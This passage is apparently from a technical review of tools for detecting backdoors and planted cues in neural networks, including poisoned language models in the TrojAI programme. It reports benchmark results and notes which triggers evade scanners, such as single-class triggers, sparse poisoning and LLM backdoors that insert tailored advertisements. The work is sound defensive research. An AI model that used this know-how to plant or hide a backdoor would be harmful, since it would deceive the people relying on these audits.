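The cause-for-concern measure didn't account for how much normal models differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt did this by training 12 ResNet-50 models in the same way from different random starting points. They then calculated an anomaly score for each explanation of the model under test:

anomaly score = average distance from the normal models' explanations / average distance between the normal models' explanations

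Suppose the normal models' heat maps for a picture differ from one another by 0.20 on average, and the suspect model's heat map differs from theirs by 0.30. The anomaly score is 0.30 divided by 0.20, or 1.5. If the suspect's heat map also differed by 0.20, the score would be 1 and nothing would seem unusual.

To test detection, Denain and Steinhardt averaged each model's anomaly scores over 50 ordinary ImageNet pictures. They counted a tool as detecting a faulty model if that model's average was higher than every normal model's. They also used the AUROC to measure how well a tool could pick out pictures containing the cue. The AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the cue has a higher anomaly score than a random picture without it, so guessing gives 50%.

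Their 24 unusual models included six with backdoors and four trained on pictures with the class number printed in the corner. Besides heat maps, they tested caricatures, which are synthetic pictures that exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to. They calculated a separate AUROC for caricatures at each of seven layers, so the table gives the range across layers and models.

| Tool | Backdoored models detected | AUROC, pictures with triggers | Number-trained models detected | AUROC, pictures with numbers |
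|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 100% | 2 of 4 | 69–80% |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 94–99% | 4 of 4 | 42–85% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 95–99% | 1 of 4 | 53–55% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 96–100% | 1 of 4 | 51–70% |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 37–93% | 1 of 4 | 39–77% |

Integrated gradients separated triggered pictures from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but identified only one of the six backdoored models when given ordinary pictures alone. Testing only on triggered pictures would therefore have greatly overstated how useful the method is to a user who does not know about the trigger.

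Caricatures showed nearly the opposite pattern. They detected all six backdoored models from ordinary pictures, but at most layers they were poor at identifying pictures with the trigger. Planting a backdoor therefore seems to change how a network processes ordinary pictures too. Detecting this change doesn't reveal what the trigger is, but it could give the user a reason to investigate.

No tool detected the model trained on pictures with blurred faces or the three trained without one of the classes. The tools did much better on models with large, general changes, such as those trained on very noisy pictures. Such models usually also have lower accuracy, so a user might discover the problem without any explanation.

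Some detection results also depend on how the researchers measure the distance between pictures, which they do by comparing the activity the pictures produce inside another network. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models when that network was AlexNet, one when it was VGG, and five when it was SqueezeNet. Denain and Steinhardt describe their overall results as robust to this choice, and the general difficulty with subtle faults remains. But one or two extra detections are not a good reason to rank one tool above another.

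The failures are stronger evidence than the successes because Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the tests easy. Their normal models differed only in their random starting points, and half of the backdoored models had 30% to 50% of their training data poisoned. In practice, a user would rarely have 12 matched normal models for comparison, and an attacker would probably poison far fewer examples.

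### What a trained classifier can detect

Users may miss an unknown cue because the explanations contain no information about it, or because they can't recognise the information that is there. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the information is there in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the user with a classifier. The classifier receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a model that relies on a cue. Its accuracy is the tool's score, so 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing.

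They had first considered using the classifier's error, measured in bits. For the best possible classifier, this has a simple interpretation:

error = 1 − D

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If reliant and clean models produce the same distribution of explanations, D is 0 and the error is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. If the explanations never overlap, D is 1 and the error is 0. In practice the classifiers were often not good enough for this relationship to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

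They planted a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole picture in two artificial datasets. dSprites contains simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes contains rendered three-dimensional objects. For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30, using new pictures.

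This table gives the accuracy over all test pictures, with dSprites first and 3dshapes second.

| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 80% / 100% | 83% / 99.6% | 72% / 99% |
| Influential training examples | 89% / 68% | 88% / 87% | 80% / 70% |
| Extracted concepts | 72% / 60% | 71% / 72% | 74% / 57% |

All of the results are above 50%, but some of the test pictures contained the cue. Pictures without it are closer to the engineer's situation, and the hardest of these came from a class that never had the cue in training. On these hardest pictures, accuracy on dSprites was 58% to 69% for heat maps and extracted concepts, and 71% to 86% for influential examples. On 3dshapes, heat maps still gave at least 98% accuracy, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in them that a person could use.

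These figures are for single explanations, but an auditor could combine many from the same model. If each guess were 60% accurate and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 explanations would be right about 98% of the time. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the classifier can make the same error on many explanations of the same model.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown spurious correlations. The information is clearly present, but the classifier had trained on 70 models that relied on the same cue, so the cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it in words. An engineer who has 70 models that rely on a hospital tag and 70 that don't has already solved the harder part of her problem.

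A stricter test would be to train the classifier on models with squares and stripes and then test it on models with noise. If it still worked, it would have learned a general sign that a model uses a shortcut. For example, a model with an easy cue might rely less on the shapes themselves. But the classifier may instead have learned an effect of one particular cue, and the published scores don't show which it learned.

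Cardozo and colleagues are more convincing about the weaknesses of the earlier measures. They made one ideal heat map that reveals the cue whenever possible and another of pure noise. The two were almost indistinguishable on the cause-for-concern measure, where the ideal map scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. Their own method scored the ideal map at 82% and the noise at 51%.

The high similarity between random maps conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues' report that random images have an SSIM close to zero. Map scaling may explain the difference, since SSIM is sensitive to it. Either way, SSIM values are hard to compare across studies.

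### Looking for patterns across many explanations

More recent methods automatically search many explanations for patterns, so users don't have to guess the cue or notice it in a single picture. SpRAy, for example, groups similar heat maps. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a copyright mark in the corner, the two kinds of heat map may form separate groups, which a person can inspect.

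In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to sort training images before trying to correct faulty models. They chose difficult conditions, with little data and very few pictures that broke the link between the cue and the class. SpRAy struggled with this severe imbalance and with complex features. This is a serious limitation because only pictures that break the link can show whether the model uses the cue or the object. The study mainly compares correction methods, so it doesn't repeat the test with human users.

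Results from sound recordings are more encouraging. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method for finding sounds that recur in the parts of recordings that most affect a classifier's output. People then listen for sounds that shouldn't affect the answer. The researchers tested the method on sets of recordings with and without a spurious correlation, and report that it reliably revealed the shortcuts the classifiers had learned. One classifier used laughter to predict applause.

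The listener doesn't need to suspect laughter beforehand, which removes the main obstacle to using TCAV. But the recordings must contain laughter, and the listener must recognise it as a shortcut. Neither condition holds for an engineer whose X-rays have no tags.

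## Can tools find a trigger when no example of it is available?

Tools can sometimes find a trigger when no example of it is available. In a survey of 1,000 people, the best tools produced pictures that helped participants pick the right trigger from a list of eight about half the time. Other tools only label a whole model as poisoned or clean. The best of these usually give poisoned test models higher scores than clean ones, but most of their alarms would be false if poisoned models were rare.

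### Constructing an input that forces an output

A heat map can use a model's gradient to score the pixels of an existing picture, while feature synthesis uses the gradient to change the picture. Suppose an engineer wants to know what makes a model output "bullfrog". She starts with random noise and repeatedly shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the "bullfrog" score, until the model is almost certain that the picture shows a bullfrog. If a smiley emoji is a planted trigger for this label, parts of a smiley may appear in the picture, because they raise the score.

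The bulging eyes of a real bullfrog raise it too, and so do many patterns that look like noise to people. Synthesis methods therefore differ mainly in how they steer the search towards pictures that a person can recognise. Casper and colleagues compared nine methods on the 12 triggers they had planted in a ResNet-50:

- Feature visualisation, in four versions, looks for a picture that strongly activates one neuron, a single unit of the network. Two versions use the output neuron for the target label, and two use neurons in the layer just before the output. In each pair, one version builds the picture from overlapping waves (Fourier) and the other uses a small network that draws patterns (CPPN).
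- The adversarial patch method adjusts a small patch while pasting it onto different photographs in random positions, so the patch has to work almost anywhere.
- Robust feature-level adversaries, in two versions, use an image generator, a network that has learned to draw realistic pictures. The first version adjusts the generator's internal activity until it draws a patch that forces the target label. The second retrains the generator, which can then produce many such patches quickly.
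- SNAFUE starts from synthetic patches of this kind and searches a collection of natural pictures for those that cause the most similar activity in the classifier. It keeps the ones that fool the classifier best, so the user sees pictures of real things.
- TABOR looks for a compact trigger that works on many pictures, in the same way as the scanner Neural Cleanse.

For each method, Casper and colleagues produced 100 pictures and kept the ten that best met its objective.

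### Searching for the smallest change

Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small change can force. The engineer needs some clean pictures but no example of the trigger. For each label, an algorithm searches for a mask M and a pattern D, which it stamps on the clean pictures with the formula that testers use to plant a trigger. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

average loss(stamped picture, chosen label) + λ × sum of the mask values

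The first term is small when the model gives the chosen label to nearly all the stamped pictures. The second grows with the size of the stamp, and λ sets how much size matters. Suppose one candidate stamp covers 400 pixels with a loss of 0.01, and another covers 9 pixels with a loss of 0.10. If λ is 0.001, the sums are 0.41 and 0.109, so the algorithm chooses the small stamp even though it works slightly less well.

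If the best stamp covers 60 to 90 pixels for nine labels and only 9 pixels for "frog", she has reason to suspect a backdoor to "frog".

The search also produces a candidate trigger, but this may look nothing like the planted one. Ya and colleagues used this method and found many working patterns far from their white square. The penalty on size also favours fragments. If a corner of the square is enough to force the label, including the rest only increases the penalty. A strange fragment can still justify an alarm, but it is much less useful for working out what to look for.

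Some triggers don't fit this search, which looks for a small stamp that works on pictures of every class. A green star that makes the model label only wallets as orangutans won't have that effect on pictures of dogs or cars, so the search may find no small stamp. A trigger that redraws the whole picture in the texture of jaguar fur covers far more than a small stamp would.

TABOR adds further penalties on the size and strength of the pattern. According to Casper and colleagues, its developers recovered triggers of a few pixels but struggled with larger, more complex ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results for small triggers, then adjusted the settings for their own triggers. For the style triggers, they relaxed the penalties and let the mask cover the whole picture.

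### What people recognised in the pictures

Casper and colleagues ran ten surveys with 100 different people in each. Nine surveys covered one method each, and the tenth showed the pictures from all nine methods together. For each of the 12 triggers, participants used the pictures to choose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. An extra question checked that participants were paying attention.

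No single method led people to the right answer more than half of the time. SNAFUE and the two versions of robust feature-level adversaries did best. Casper and colleagues had themselves developed SNAFUE and one of those two versions. TABOR and the Fourier versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing success.

Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the output neuron for the target label. Casper and colleagues think the network usually recognises a trigger through the combined activity of many neurons, so a picture of any one of them may show something irrelevant. Combining the pictures from all nine methods gave the best result overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

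None of the methods helped people find the four style triggers. Most build a patch or a single object, which may be a poor way to represent a texture that covers a whole photograph. People may also struggle to recognise a style in a distorted picture.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. People did better and more consistently, but the gap in scores may exaggerate the difference in ability because the two were scored differently. A person's answer counted as either right or wrong, whereas CLIP's score was the confidence it assigned to the right option. If CLIP ranked the right trigger first with 40% confidence, it would score 0.4, while a person who chose the same trigger would score 1.

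The survey was easier than the task an engineer faces, because she has no list of eight possible triggers and doesn't know the target label. If she inspected ten pictures for each of the classifier's 1,000 labels, she would have 10,000 pictures to look at, and nearly all of them would show ordinary features of their classes.

Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more than heat maps with less input, because heat maps need a picture that contains the trigger. This requirement is a disadvantage, but the results are hard to compare directly because Casper and colleagues graded the heat maps by their correlation with the patch and the synthesis methods by people's answers to a multiple-choice question.

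### The SaTML 2024 competition

Casper and a co-author of the survey then invited other researchers to do better on the same network, in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the best earlier score in the survey was 49%. Entrants could supply ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 known triggers, and a new group of 100 people would answer the same kind of question.

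The 49% includes lucky guesses. If a share r of answers came from people who recognised the trigger and everyone else guessed, then r + (1 − r)/8 = 0.49, which gives r = 42%. Accuracy also differed widely between kinds of trigger. If people were only guessing on the four style triggers, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight to average 49% overall.

Jieun Yun's team set a new record by improving the method that retrains an image generator. The generator produces a patch, a program pastes it into a photograph, and the algorithm adjusts the generator until the classifier gives the target label. The team added a penalty for patches that resemble the target class, so that a search for the "bullfrog" trigger would be less likely to produce a picture of a bullfrog.

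They also compared the poisoned network with a clean one. After poisoning, a network may start to confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger. A patch that the network assigns to one of these newly confused classes is a better candidate for the trigger than one that only makes the network predict the target class. They used this comparison for the natural-object triggers and chose the best patches from several training runs.

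The second challenge was closer to a real search. The network contained four more backdoors whose triggers the organisers kept secret, and entrants could use any method to guess them, though the entrants seem to have known the target labels.

| Target label | Secret trigger | Attack success rate | Entries that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
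| Coho salmon | Chair | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

Yun's team and Angus Nicolson each found all four triggers. The entry that used SNAFUE wrongly proposed boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag" and a barrel as the trigger for "drum". Both objects look like ordinary features of their target classes, and these features probably hid the weaker signals from the triggers.

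The weakest backdoor, the chair, was easier to find than the strongest, the potted plant. Four triggers are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a backdoor with a low success rate can still be recovered. A low success rate is therefore a less convincing explanation for why some synthesis methods failed earlier on forks and apples.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. It builds on TCAV, which needs example images of each concept, but TextCAVs needs only the concept's name. CLIP turns the name into a list of numbers, and a simple layer translates this list into a direction inside the classifier. TextCAVs then tests that direction much as TCAV does. A language model supplied the candidate concepts by listing words related to each ImageNet class.

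Like Yun's team, Nicolson compared the poisoned network with a clean one, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and looked for concepts that affected the target label only in the poisoned network. This rules out boxing gloves, which presumably raise the "punching bag" score in both. The comparison was possible because the organisers had poisoned a publicly available ResNet-50. An engineer who receives a model from an unknown source may have no clean version to compare it with.

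Two other entries show how hard it is to steer the search. FEUD reconstructs a rough trigger, describes it in words using CLIP, and then redraws it with an image generator. This gave the most realistic pictures, and the team found three of the four secret triggers. Prototype Generation steers the search as little as possible, to avoid drawing sensible-looking objects that the network doesn't use. Its developers also found three, but the ordinary features of the target class often obscured the known triggers.

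Casper and colleagues conclude from the competition and the earlier survey that several methods can help people find patch and natural-object triggers. Style triggers are still hard to find.

### How TrojAI tested model scanners

If a scanner could reliably identify poisoned models, a buyer could reject them without knowing the trigger. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to develop such scanners. It announced the programme in 2019, began work in 2020 and in 2022 expanded it to include removing backdoors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped create the test models and ran the competing scanners.

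Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the results. The testers trained 19,264 models, and about half contained a backdoor.

| Task | Sets of models | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Language tasks such as sentiment and question answering | 6 | 6,882 |
| Cybersecurity, such as malware detection | 6 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
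| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

In the early rounds, the testers pasted artificial traffic signs onto street scenes and used coloured polygons as triggers. Later triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others were filters, such as a sepia tone, applied to the whole picture. Some models contained up to four triggers.

The backdoors had to take different forms in other tasks. A patch on a zebra made one object-detection model overlook that animal while still detecting the rest of the herd. A reinforcement-learning agent that normally crossed a grid safely walked into lava when the trigger was present. A poisoned language model answered the user's question correctly, then added an advertisement for an invented product.

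Teams received some models labeled as clean or poisoned and used them to develop a scanner. They then submitted the scanner to NIST, which ran it on other models that the teams couldn't inspect. Teams got about 1,000 training models in early rounds and far fewer in later ones, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned model.

TrojAI first scored each scanner by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a scanner gives a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At 99.99%, it is 9.2. A scanner that always answers 50% gets 0.69. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. TrojAI later switched to the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random poisoned model gets a higher score than a random clean one.

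The two measures can give very different results. On the image classifiers of August 2020, a scanner from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71, which means it ranked poisoned models above clean ones clearly more often than guessing would. But its cross-entropy was 6.19, so its probabilities were badly misleading if taken literally.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's internal numbers, or weights, without running the model. A program calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and sometimes eigenvalues, which summarise how the layer stretches its input in different directions. A second classifier then learns from these statistics to separate clean models from poisoned ones.

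Scanners that use a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones can work well and quickly. One had an AUROC of 0.99 on a set of PDF malware detectors, 0.95 on question-answering models and 0.75 on object detectors. But the classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds of model, so somebody must already have models similar to the one under suspicion. The same is true of the classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained on explanations.

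The order of the neurons creates another difficulty. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the network's list of weights but not its output. Two networks that work in the same way can therefore have quite different lists, which is a problem for a classifier that compares them position by position. One TrojAI team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by size.

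When the models came from different random starting points, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. But for ResNets with a common starting point, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80. Their neurons were already in the same order, so sorting only discarded information about each weight's position.

The same team ran a version of the test missing from Cardozo and colleagues' work. They trained their scanner on clothing classifiers with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on classifiers with the other. The AUROC reached 0.99. The two backdoors must have left similar traces in the weights, at least in these small networks, even though the triggers looked different.

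Larger models are harder to scan this way. A small network has to change some of its weights a lot to learn a backdoor, whereas a large one can spread the change over many weights. A large network also gives the second classifier more statistics to consider, which makes overfitting more likely when there are few labelled models. Reese and colleagues report that detection declines as models grow, but caution that differences in design partly confound the comparison.

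### Reconstructing a trigger to classify the model

Trigger inversion, the other main family of methods, is based on Neural Cleanse. It searches for a pattern that forces a suspicious output and uses the pattern's size or effectiveness to classify the model. It takes much more computing time than weight analysis but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew larger.

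A third approach uses an explanation method inside the scanner. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) start with clean pictures and a label the model did not choose. For a photograph of a stop sign, for example, they use integrated gradients to calculate how much each neuron in the last layer before the output contributes to the "speed limit" score. If "speed limit" is the target label of a backdoor, the neurons that respond to the trigger should be among the largest contributors, even though the photograph doesn't contain the trigger.

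They then force the highest-ranked neurons to become very active, a few at a time, and measure the model's accuracy. In a poisoned model, accuracy should drop sharply after only a few neurons, because activating them has nearly the same effect as showing the model the trigger. In a clean model, it should fall more gradually. A classifier trained on labelled models then decides whether the model is poisoned.

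The table compares this scanner with others on the first three rounds, all from 2020. The last row, taken from the programme's final report, gives the scores of a team led by Purdue University on withheld models. Sikka and colleagues scored the other three scanners on parts of the public set, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
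| Neural Cleanse | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Cassandra (based on small adversarial changes) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Attribution to unchosen labels | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Purdue's trigger inversion | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on the first round, which should have been the easiest because every trigger was a polygon that worked on all classes. Sikka and colleagues suggest that the models had too few labels. With only five, the scanner had few others to compare when judging whether one label's stamp was unusually small. Purdue's results show that the general approach could work much better.

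The performance of Sikka and colleagues' scanner depended heavily on the type of backdoor. In the second round, its AUROC was 0.95 for triggers that affected every class, 0.63 for those that affected two and 0.55 for those that affected only one. It was also lower for filters (0.65) than for polygons (0.83). Someone could therefore make a backdoor harder to detect by having it affect fewer classes.

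An analysis by the Indiana team suggests a reason. The team measures how far a backdoored model's behaviour differs from a clean model's across all inputs, and shows that this distance depends partly on the share of inputs on which the trigger works. If a trigger affects only one of 20 equally common classes, adding it can set off the backdoor on at most 5% of ordinary inputs. The model can then behave almost exactly like a clean one, so a scanner has less to detect.

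### What TrojAI learned

Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds, which they describe as the rounds in which the approach achieved acceptable results. The best AUROC was above 0.9 in 15 of them, and the lowest score was 0.71, on models that detect malicious network traffic. The programme had 25 sets of models for detection, so an average over the 17 would probably overstate how well the approach works in general.

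The teams also had to work hard to adapt their scanners to each new kind of task. A scanner that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models. The programme's high scores therefore came from different specialised scanners.

Two teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round on large language models, but the backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find. This partly explains why the final report still describes these models as an unsolved security problem and calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

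The testers had trained the models to respond to fixed phrases with fixed text. A model poisoned with many examples of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the whole phrase when given only "mercury". Purdue's scanner, BAIT, tried to reconstruct the fixed response, and its AUROC averaged 0.98 on a wider collection of 125 language models. Methods that searched for a trigger and a response together averaged 0.61.

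The testers then developed less obvious backdoors, including the one that adds advertisements. The model writes a new advertisement to suit each question, so scanners have no fixed response to reconstruct. The list of trigger-inversion results omits the later round of instruction-following models. The perfect score from April 2024 is therefore weak evidence that scanners could find a backdoor whose effect varies with the conversation.

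False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained clean model may consistently confuse two classes, which can look like the effect of a trigger. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a model, can alter the output of even an accurate clean model. Shortcuts that clean models learn by themselves can also cause false alarms.

To reduce the confusion, the TrojAI testers trained models to be accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, and left out those that didn't meet their accuracy standard. This made it easier to measure whether a scanner could detect a backdoor. But buyers will also encounter clean models of lower quality, and scanners may raise more false alarms on those than on the TrojAI models.

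### Why most alarms could be false

About half of TrojAI's models contained a backdoor, which gives testers plenty of models with and without one. Backdoors are presumably much rarer among models collected from the internet, so a larger proportion of a scanner's alarms would be false there, even if it worked equally well.

Suppose a scanner flags 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a set of 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean models, it flags 4,500 poisoned models and 500 clean ones, so 90% of its flags are correct.

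Now suppose that only 1% of the 10,000 models are poisoned. The scanner flags 90 of the 100 poisoned models, but also 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general:

share of correct alarms = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of models that are poisoned. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it is based on comparing one poisoned model with one clean model, so it doesn't depend on p.

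The rates in this example are also fairly generous. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves with the same spread, a scanner with these rates has an AUROC of about 0.96. The best trigger-inversion scanner scored below that in 12 of TrojAI's 17 listed rounds.

If 1% of models are poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct. Demonstrating such a low rate takes many clean models. If a scanner raised no false alarms on 300 clean models, a tester could only just be 95% confident that its true rate was below 1%. The largest test set in TrojAI had 504 models, of which about 250 would have been clean. The language-model round with the perfect score had only 12 test models. If six were clean and a scanner raised no alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

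A buyer could use a second scanner to check the flagged models. If it had the same rates and made independent errors, it would flag 81 of the 90 poisoned models and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so 45% of the models flagged by both scanners would be poisoned. The improvement would be smaller if both scanners reacted to the same harmless quirks in a model.

The buyer also has to decide what to do with a flagged model. TrojAI tested ways to remove a backdoor without discarding the model, but none could guarantee complete removal, and repairs usually reduced accuracy somewhat. If the buyer repaired every model flagged by the first scanner, about 92% of the repaired models would have had no planted backdoor.

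A scanner with these rates is more useful for ruling out a backdoor than for confirming one. Of the 8,920 models it does not flag, only 10 are poisoned, so an unflagged model has about a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, down from 1% before the scan. This holds only if the scanner detects real attackers' backdoors as often as it detected those in the test. Sikka and colleagues' results for triggers that affect a single class suggest that an attacker could make detection much less likely.

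## Do data-auditing and bias-discovery tools find planted cues?

Tools that search the training data have recovered nearly all the poisoned examples when the attack had changed those examples' labels and they made up at least 5% of one class. Tools that search a model's errors have done less well. In one comparison, the best tool found 88% of the failures planted in simple drawings and 48% of those planted in photographs, although the scoring was more lenient for photographs. These tools also need data on which the model makes mistakes, and a model with a planted cue may make hardly any mistakes on ordinary data.

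### Finding poison inside the model

Suppose an attacker adds 500 pictures of aeroplanes, each with one grey pixel, to a class of 5,000 pictures of birds. The two groups would be hard to separate by comparing the raw pictures, because photographs differ in so many other ways. But a network trained on them learns that the grey pixel strongly indicates "bird" and amplifies this signal. In the later layers, the numbers that represent the aeroplanes therefore differ from those that represent the birds in a consistent direction.

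Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this direction to find the poison. They train a network on the suspect data and then examine one label at a time. They calculate the average representation for the label, find the direction v in which the representations vary most, and give each picture a score:

outlier score = ((representation − average) · v)²

If the average is (2, 1) and v is (1, 0), a bird at (3, 4) scores 1 and an aeroplane at (8, 1) scores 36. The method removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

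Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poison if the average clean and poisoned representations are far enough apart:

squared distance ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poison's share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. The formula requires a distance of about 7.7σ if 10% of the class is poison and 24.5σ if only 1% is. The method can work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

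The tests used CIFAR-10 and 18 attacks whose trigger was a dot, an X or an L. With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the method removed 97.4% of them across all the attacks, and with 500 it removed 99.8%. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the new network gave the target label to only 2.0% of triggered pictures, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The method did worst on triggers that the network had learned poorly. The attack for which it left 57 poisoned images had a success rate of 74%. It never left more than one poisoned image when 250 were enough for a success rate of at least 95%. The two worst cases appear to be single-pixel triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* similarly reports that, on CIFAR-10, clustering separates poisoned images badly when the trigger is a single pixel.

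Removing poisoned pictures is easier than identifying them. The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the algorithm removes one and a half times that many from every class. If the limit is 250, it removes 3,750 pictures from the ten classes, of which at most 250 are poisoned. Accuracy hardly changed, staying at 92% to 93%. But a person who looked through the removed pictures to find the trigger would see at least 14 clean ones for every poisoned one.

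### Clustering the network's activity

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) groups the examples instead of scoring them. A poisoned network outputs "speed limit" either because it recognises a speed-limit sign or because it recognises a stop sign with a sticker, and its internal activity should differ between the two cases.

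They record the activity of the last hidden layer for every training example and take one label at a time. They compress each record to ten numbers, then use k-means, an algorithm that splits the examples into two groups around two centres. It always produces two groups, even when the class is clean, so they tried three ways to tell whether one of them is poison:

- They compared the sizes of the groups. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, whereas poison formed a smaller group. This works badly if there is a lot of poison. One poisoned class split 29% to 71%, and two clean ones split 30% to 70%.
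- They measured how clearly the two groups separate, using the silhouette score. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap.
- They trained a new network without the suspect group and used it to classify that group. Clean examples mostly got their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly got the label of the class they came from. The ratio of own labels to the most common other label was at least 3.5 for clean groups and at most 0.13 for poisoned ones. This check was the most reliable, but it requires more training.

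On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, Chen and colleagues' clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. The method also sorted every example correctly for traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison and film reviews with 10%. It still worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images from three other classes, so it wasn't just splitting the class by digit.

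Their method can also show the user what the trigger is. For the film reviews, they listed the main topics in each group. The smaller group contained 479 supposedly negative reviews, and its most prominent words included "good", "fun" and a slightly shortened form of the planted signature "travelerthehorse". For traffic signs, a mosaic of the smaller group showed stop signs with a sticker, all labelled as speed limits. Unlike with TCAV, the user didn't have to suspect a sticker beforehand.

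### How much poison is enough, and which cues leave no trace

The poisoning rates of 5% to 33% are shares of a single class, whereas the one image in 3,000 that Casper and colleagues altered for a trigger is a share of the whole dataset. In ImageNet, one in 3,000 is about 330 pictures. If they all get the label "bullfrog", they join about 1,000 genuine bullfrogs and make up about a quarter of the class. A trigger that is rare in the dataset can therefore still be common enough within its target class for these methods.

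An attacker may need much less poison, though. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the method for models trained on program code and reports that every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Neither of the 2018 studies tested image or text classes with so little poison.

Both methods assume that the poison is a minority within its class and has changed labels. The shortcut that Adebayo and colleagues planted in hand X-rays breaks both assumptions, because every X-ray in the class has a tag and the right label, so there is no untagged group to separate out. Activation clustering also failed on backdoors that nobody had planted. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores for sets of clean images overlapped with those for sets that included triggered images,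 and many clean sets scored higher.

### Grouping a model's mistakes

Someone who has only the finished model and some labelled test data can look for patterns in the model's mistakes. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs have relied on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. Such a model tends to miss collapsed lungs without drains, which are the most urgent cases because they are untreated. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain, the user can't compare the model's accuracy with and without one. Slice discovery tries to find the group of cases the model misses, using the images and the model's errors.

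*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this in three steps. Suppose a model has learned to detect birds partly by the sky behind them.

1. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, and so do a picture and a phrase that describes it.
2. An algorithm forms groups of pictures that look alike, have the same true label and get the same prediction. One group might contain empty skies that the model labels "bird".
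3. The algorithm averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then describes the group with the phrase whose embedding best matches the result, in this case perhaps "sky".

In the second step, the fit between a picture and a group depends on this product:

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

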